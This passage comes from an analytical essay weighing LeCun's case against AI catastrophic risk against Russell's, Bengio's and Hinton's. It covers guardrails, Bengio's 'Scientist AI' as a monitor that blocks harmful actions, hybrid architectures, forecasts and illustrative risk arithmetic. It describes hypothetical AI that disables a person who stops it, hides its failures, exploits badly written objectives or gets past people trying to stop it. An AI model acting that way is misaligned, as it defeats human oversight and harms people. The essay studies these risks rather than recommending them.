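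Late in the exchange, LeCun objected that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained systems to reach an objective, and the systems then ran without using it. This was a reasonable answer in 2019, but LeCun's own design, objective-driven AI, uses its objective every time it plans. Russell's argument therefore applies more to that design than to a language model that only continues a text.

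The two sides also seemed to disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not. In a later review, Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, complained that nobody had identified the real question, which is how likely seeking power is to be the best plan, given the environment and the objectives a machine might have. Russell proved that seeking power can be the best plan and LeCun showed that it isn't always, but neither estimated how often it would be.

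### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

LeCun's best-known reassurance is that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. On social media, he has said that orangutans lack the drive to dominate found in chimpanzees, baboons and wolves. He also argues that the smartest people don't usually run countries, and that politicians often have staff who are smarter than they are but don't want to replace them. He expects AI to be like those staff, and told Manyika that "we will still be their boss."

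LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't create a wish for power. A more intelligent world model predicts better, and better prediction doesn't imply any preference about what happens. This answers the claim that a machine will want to rule simply because it is intelligent.

Russell's robot disables a person because the person is stopping it from fetching the coffee, not because it wants to rule. Similarly, people have endangered orangutans mainly by clearing forests for timber and farmland, which requires no wish to dominate them. LeCun told Russell that such instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, and gave the orangutan's lack of interest in dominating others as evidence. But an orangutan that feeds alone has little to gain by controlling others, so instrumental convergence would also predict that it doesn't try to.

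LeCun's comparison with staff also leaves out why staff obey. They fear losing their salaries or breaking the law, they have consciences, and few of them could take over if they tried. LeCun's guardrails would have to serve as the equivalent of a conscience, so the comparison describes the result he hopes for without giving a separate reason to expect it.

### Companies, laws and jet engines

LeCun thinks people already have plenty of practice controlling superhuman entities, because companies and governments can do things no individual can. Laws and penalties change what is in a company's interest, much as guardrails change which plan best meets a machine's objective. He expects machines to be much easier to control than companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas a legislature can only punish a company and hope it responds.

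Russell answered with the example of oil companies, which he said had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and outmanoeuvred the rest of humanity. LeCun had already conceded that control of companies and governments "occasionally fails", and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. Companies obey laws partly because courts and police are stronger than they are, and because employees can refuse orders or report crimes. LeCun's point about direct access holds as long as people keep that access and notice the problem in time.

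They also argued about Facebook, where LeCun worked. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks and time spent in the app after seeing the bad effects, and he considered this ordinary maintenance. Russell replied that competent engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, a mistake LeCun had said only stupid people would make. Both were right. Facebook could correct its mistake because the harm was gradual and the system did nothing to prevent the correction.

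The jet engine is LeCun's model for this kind of improvement. Early jetliners lost wings, he reminded Russell, and engineers learned from it. He expects gradual progress to leave time for the same with AI. He told Thompson that the chance of "some AI system" doing something dangerous to at least some people was about the same as the chance that your next flight will blow up. This compares a whole population with a single flight. If ten million AI systems each had a one-in-ten-million chance of a dangerous failure, the chance of at least one failure would be

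1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000,000 ≈ 63%

Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world, while AI has almost no regulation. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving assistance also needs testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm is small. His answer works for single-purpose products, which a regulator can test for their intended use, but a general assistant that can plan in any field would be much harder to certify.

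The comparison with jet engines is probably sound for most robots. If a robot knocks over a shelf, engineers will improve the guardrail, and the next version will be safer. The comparison is weaker for a system that can hide its failures or whose first serious failure people can't reverse. A planner, unlike an aircraft, may also find the conditions its engineers forgot to test, simply by searching for the plan that best meets its objective. Bengio ended the 2019 exchange with a similar worry, writing that as systems become more powerful, they find it easier to exploit a badly written objective and their mistakes do more harm, which leaves little time to react.

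### Bengio's alternative

Bengio has since proposed building AI without goals. In an interview reported by World Economic Forum (2026), he says that "AIs have goals that we did not put in" and compares training one to raising a tiger cub without knowing what kind of adult it will be. He calls his design "Scientist AI", a system that would make predictions without preferring any outcome, as the laws of physics do. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes training it on data that labels verified facts differently from people's unverified claims. Users could then ask what the system takes to be true instead of what a person would say, and the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

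Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposed that such a predictor could also act as a guardrail for systems that do have goals. It could estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high.

LeCun rejected the premise in February 2026, after Bengio had presented the idea at a summit in Delhi. "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective," he wrote in a post reproduced on the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). He agreed with Bengio that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but said this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended "the exact opposite", that AI systems should have goals and that engineers should design them so that they can do nothing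 except fulfil those goals within their guardrails.

LeCun's first claim is too strong. A weather program can produce useful forecasts without having any goal about the weather. Its developers trained or tuned it to be accurate, but a training objective is different from a goal that a system pursues in the world. LeCun's own design contains the same distinction, since the world model only predicts and the cost module supplies the preferences. Scientist AI resembles his world model without the cost module and the actor.

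His case is stronger if he means that people will want machines that act. A predictor can identify which drug is likely to work, but somebody still has to run the laboratory, and companies will pay for a system that does it. Bengio has moved some way towards this view. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he said new research could turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees (Wiblin, 2026). Critics quoted there doubt the approach would be so reliable in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

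Attaching Scientist AI to a planner would also bring back Byrnes's problem, because the planner could find harmful actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. One advantage of Bengio's version is that the predictor is supposed to estimate its own uncertainty. If a plan is unlike anything in the training data, the predictor should output a wide range of possible harm, and the system could refuse to act. LeCun told Manyika that future AI should also be able to predict how reliable its predictions are, but he was explaining curiosity, which would make the machine try the uncertain action to see what happens.

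## Whether the argument removes the risk or postpones it

On one slide of his Harvard lecture, LeCun claimed that language models cannot approach human-level intelligence and that machines will eventually surpass people in all domains. "We should welcome that not fear it," he added. If he is right about both, any danger from superhuman machines will come from designs that nobody has built yet, and his argument about language models reduces the total risk only if those designs are safer.

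### Two paths to the same danger

Let L be the chance that language models reach a dangerous level of capability, and D the chance that some other design does if they don't. Let c_L and c_D be the chances that a catastrophe then follows. The total is

risk = L · c_L + (1 − L) · D · c_D

Suppose somebody puts L at 50%, D at 90% and both chances of catastrophe at 10%. LeCun then persuades them that language models are very unlikely to become dangerously intelligent, and they lower L to 5%.

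Before: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9.5%

After: 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 9.1%

In this example, LeCun is almost completely right about language models, but the overall risk hardly changes. It would fall much further if later designs were much safer. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

| Chance of catastrophe from a dangerously capable later design | Total risk if L is 50% | Total risk if L is 5% |
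|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 17.6% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.6% |

LeCun presumably has something like the bottom row in mind, since he compares later machines to airliners. In the top row, the failure of language models makes the world more dangerous, which happens whenever c_D is greater than c_L/D (about 11% here). This isn't absurd, because people can read a language model's chain of thought, though that may be of limited use, and can't read the predicted states of a JEPA. LeCun thinks language models are the unsafe kind. But then his argument depends almost entirely on the design premise, and nobody has yet tested his guardrails.

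The formula covers only the first design to become dangerous, although others could follow, and it treats the two paths as separate. It also leaves out timing, so a catastrophe in 2045 counts the same as one in 2028, even though the later date would give people 17 more years to prevent it.

### LeCun's forecasts

In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told the US Senate that all three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, including LeCun, expected human-level AI in a few years to a few decades. LeCun's later forecasts fit that range, but they aren't all about human-level AI. *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024) quotes him as saying human-level AI could be "years to decades" away. In Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), the question was whether humanity would create the smartest mind it had ever known. By May 2026, he was saying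 only that human-level AI was not coming any time soon, according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026).

| Date | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Human-level AI will take "at least a decade and probably much more" | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| October 2024 | Making his design work will take years, "if not a decade" | *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* |
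| January 2025 | A new kind of architecture will emerge within three to five years | World Economic Forum |
| July 2025 | Being on a good path will take at least five years; machines may match people within a decade | Digital Watch |
| January 2026 | Human-level AI will arrive within about ten years (from a summary, not a transcript) | Stellar Moments |
| February 2026 | The smartest mind ever will arrive "possibly not in" his lifetime | Digital Watch |
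| April 2026 | Within five years, researchers may at best be convinced they are on a good path | Lecture at Brown University |

In July 2025, LeCun said that five years was the shortest time he could imagine for being on a good path, and that it would probably take longer "because it's almost always harder than we think". This forecast is often shortened to "five to ten years", including in the summary above the transcript, but that is a stronger claim than he made. Still, his forecasts in the table shifted slightly. In March 2024 he thought human-level AI would take at least a decade, and by July 2025 he thought it might arrive within one.

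In Delhi, LeCun pointed out that researchers have been predicting human-level AI within ten years for about seventy years and have always been wrong. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that it will arrive soon. But he has erred in the other direction about language models. In his Harvard slides of March 2024, he called them bad at mathematics, and less than two years later, in Delhi, he said that AI systems win mathematics olympiads.

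LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, may not be the first to build a system that surpasses language models. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, has a median forecast of May 2028 for AMI Labs' first public release. It gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

A decade might be enough time to prepare legislation. The EU's AI Act came into force a little over three years after it was first proposed in April 2021, though most of its duties were due to apply later. Research is much less predictable. Catastrophic forgetting has had no general solution for more than 35 years. Jet engines, LeCun's favourite comparison, took decades of work, which also suggests that a decade may be too short.

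Geoffrey Hinton's dates are closer to LeCun's than the tone of their disagreement suggests. Williams (2026) reports in *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* that Hinton expects humanity to find out within a decade, if not sooner, whether it can manage the risks. Others think there is far less time. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes lectures that Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in November 2026 as a "three-year alarm bell", and the EU needed more than three years to pass one law.

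### What the extra years are worth

Delay can reduce the risk even if it doesn't remove it. Suppose that each year researchers have a chance s of finding a reliable way to control the later machines, and that the 10% chance of catastrophe applies only if they haven't found it. After n years,

c_D = 10% · (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 5%, a ten-year delay lowers c_D to about 6%, and with L at 5%, the total risk falls from 9.1% to 5.6%. If s is 1%, the total risk falls only to 8.2%. So the value of the delay depends mostly on how much people can learn before the machines exist.

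LeCun expects researchers to learn how to make the new systems safe by building them. He told Thompson in 2025 that the systems would start at about the level of a rat or a cat, which would leave "some time to figure out how to make those systems safe". But no cat-level planner exists yet for researchers to practise on. Safety researchers now work largely on language models, and LeCun says the new systems will be "very different in the design". Methods for training a chatbot to refuse requests, or for monitoring what it writes to itself, may be of little use on a machine that plans without words. Much of the decade could pass before the most relevant safety work can start.

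Rules and institutions should transfer better to new architectures. In his Senate statement, Bengio proposed that developers of potentially catastrophic AI should have to demonstrate its safety before fully training or deploying it, and that a regulator should hold an off-switch. Neither proposal is limited to a particular architecture. His idea of using computing power to decide which systems to register is more vulnerable to a change of architecture. LeWorldModel trains in a few hours on one graphics processor, and if capable world models need similarly little computing power, a threshold written for language models would not cover them. Bengio did say the threshold would have to change as the technology became more efficient.

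Gradual progress is only useful if people can tell how far it has gone. In Delhi, LeCun argued that no series of tests will establish whether machines are more intelligent than humans, because intelligence is a collection of abilities and, above all, the ability to learn new ones quickly. This view is sensible, but it weakens his reassurance. If no test can identify the point at which a machine becomes dangerous, developers might pass it without noticing. A planner might also understand furniture only as well as a cat does, yet write software better than any person, so comparing it to an animal wouldn't help anyone judge how worried to be.

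LeCun's expectation of gradual progress is also in some tension with his expectation of a new architecture. Language models improve along trends that people have measured for years. There is no such trend for a design that doesn't work yet, and when it does work, the data centres built for language models will be there to run it. At Davos in January 2025 LeCun called the coming change "another revolution". His best answer, which he gave to Fridman, is that the new systems need separate advances in learning from video, memory, reasoning and planning at several levels, and that combining them will take still more time. This makes an overnight leap unlikely, but there could still be a large jump when somebody adds the last missing part.

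LeCun also expects any breakthrough to spread fast, and reminded Fridman that others had reproduced AlphaGo within three months. If so, no single developer would stay far ahead for long. That would ease the worry about one machine overpowering everyone, but it would also mean that careless developers had the same method three months after careful ones.

If the risk is only postponed, the delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare. In Seoul, 박 reports, LeCun opposed calls to slow AI development. In his Fortune interview, according to Forlini, he called the warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI "incredibly destructive" for everybody. He told Fridman that jet engine makers have no separate safety group because a better engine is also a safer one, and that AI needs no "specific provisions" for safety either. If governments and companies take that advice, safety will depend on what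 they happen to learn from ordinary product development.

### Language models that help to build their replacements

LeCun exempts mathematics and software from his argument. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, a 2026 interview, he says that manipulating symbols is "the substrate of reasoning" in both fields. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so language models could speed up the search for the machines that are supposed to replace them, without ever reaching human level themselves.

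How much time this saves depends on the share of the work they can speed up. If a project would take T years, and AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast, the new time is

T · (1 − f + f/k)

If AI makes 20% of the work in a ten-year project ten times faster, the project takes 8.2 years. At 50% it takes 5.5 years, and at 80% it takes 2.8. The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain, so even infinitely fast AI couldn't bring the total below five years if it applied to only half the work.

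LeCun would probably put f fairly low. Robots gather experience in real time, large training runs take months, and he thinks the hard part is having the right idea. Stellar Moments summarises him as saying that breakthroughs appear in obscure papers which nobody notices until about five years later. Epoch AI's finding that current models reuse existing ideas supports him. However, METR found it plausible in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research. LeCun said in Delhi that AI is "certainly going to accelerate scientific progress", although he cited economists who expect it to add only about 0.6% a year to productivity. That figure averages the whole economy, including restaurants and building sites, so it is weak evidence about AI research, which is done largely in code.

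The same tools would speed up safety research. If safety research and the research on building the machines both went twice as fast, the machines would arrive earlier, but with about as much safety work finished. Safety research may speed up less, though, because it is harder to check automatically whether a robot's guardrails would hold in an unforeseen situation than whether it picked up a cup. Parliaments and courts would speed up very little. A law that takes three years would be ready in time if the machines were ten years away, but not if they were 2.8 years away.

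### Hybrids

LeCun doesn't expect language models to disappear. He told Thompson they would still be useful for turning thoughts into language, and in Gamble's interview he said that "language will serve as an interface to a system that thinks". When Thompson asked whether language models would never reach human intelligence, LeCun answered that "something will get there" and that people would no longer call it a language model. Many of the machines on the second path may therefore contain a language model, and their safety will depend on which part makes the decisions.

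| How the parts fit together | What chooses the action | What the planner's guardrails could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A language model turns the request into an objective, and a planner does the rest | The planner | A mistranslated request |
| A language model suggests plans, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module picks one | The cost module | Harm that the world model doesn't predict |
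| A language model runs the whole job and consults a world model when it chooses to | The language model | Anything it does without consulting the world model |

LeCun wants something like the first arrangement. The third is the easiest for companies that already sell language-model agents, since they would only be adding one more tool. But it would also give language models an ability they now lack, and LeCun thinks they aren't an existential threat because they lack it. He told Gamble he couldn't understand how anyone would build agents that don't predict the consequences of their actions. An agent that predicts them would probably cause fewer accidents, but it would also be better at getting past people trying to stop it.

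Hybrids raise the total risk considerably. If L stays at 5% and D at 90%, but half of the later machines are hybrids with a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other half follow LeCun's design with a 0.1% chance, the total is about 4.8%, eight times the 0.6% in the bottom row of the table. The design premise reduces the risk only from machines that follow the design. LeCun more or less conceded this when he told Fridman that of the many groups building intelligent systems, "some of them are going to succeed" at making them safe, and he relies on those to police the rest.

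### Doubting language models and still worrying about AI

Thompson had planned to put LeCun and Hinton on stage together. While preparing, he concluded that they disagreed about whether AI's intelligence has limits and whether an AI system would ever act against its creators' interests. People can answer those two questions in any combination, and leading researchers hold different combinations of answers.

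Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports Hinton's warning that companies are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind. But according to Williams, the accident Hinton thinks possible within a year is a temporary blackout of electricity grids or financial systems, which wouldn't require anything close to human-level intelligence.

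Bengio gave the Senate two reasons for acting immediately. Companies might develop human-level AI soon, and solutions will take time to develop and put into place. LeCun's forecasts address only the first. Bengio also said that an AI able to design a lethal, highly transmissible virus would be very dangerous "even if it struggled with other tasks", so he rejects the danger premise as well. He wanted several non-profit laboratories in different democracies, so that if one AI went rogue, the others could help defend against it. This is much like LeCun's idea of AI police, except that Bengio would put democratic governments in charge.

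Stuart Russell's concern never depended on language models, since he was arguing with LeCun about the coffee robot three years before ChatGPT. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell also argues against taking comfort from a distant date. He compares it to humanity sending an out-of-office reply after an advanced alien civilisation writes to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years.

Gary Marcus is the clearest example of someone who accepts LeCun's premise about the limits of language models but still wants strict regulation. The Decoder notes that he proposes to overcome those limits by combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to require safety reviews, like those for new medicines, before companies widely deploy new AI systems. That spring he had also signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the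 most powerful models, as had Bengio and Russell. Marcus sees unreliability as part of the danger because companies are giving important jobs to systems that don't understand what they are doing.

LeCun could be right about the limits of language models, and the risk might still be postponed by only a few years. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the chance of human-level AI within the decade at 50%, though not from models built exactly like today's, according to Fortune (2026).
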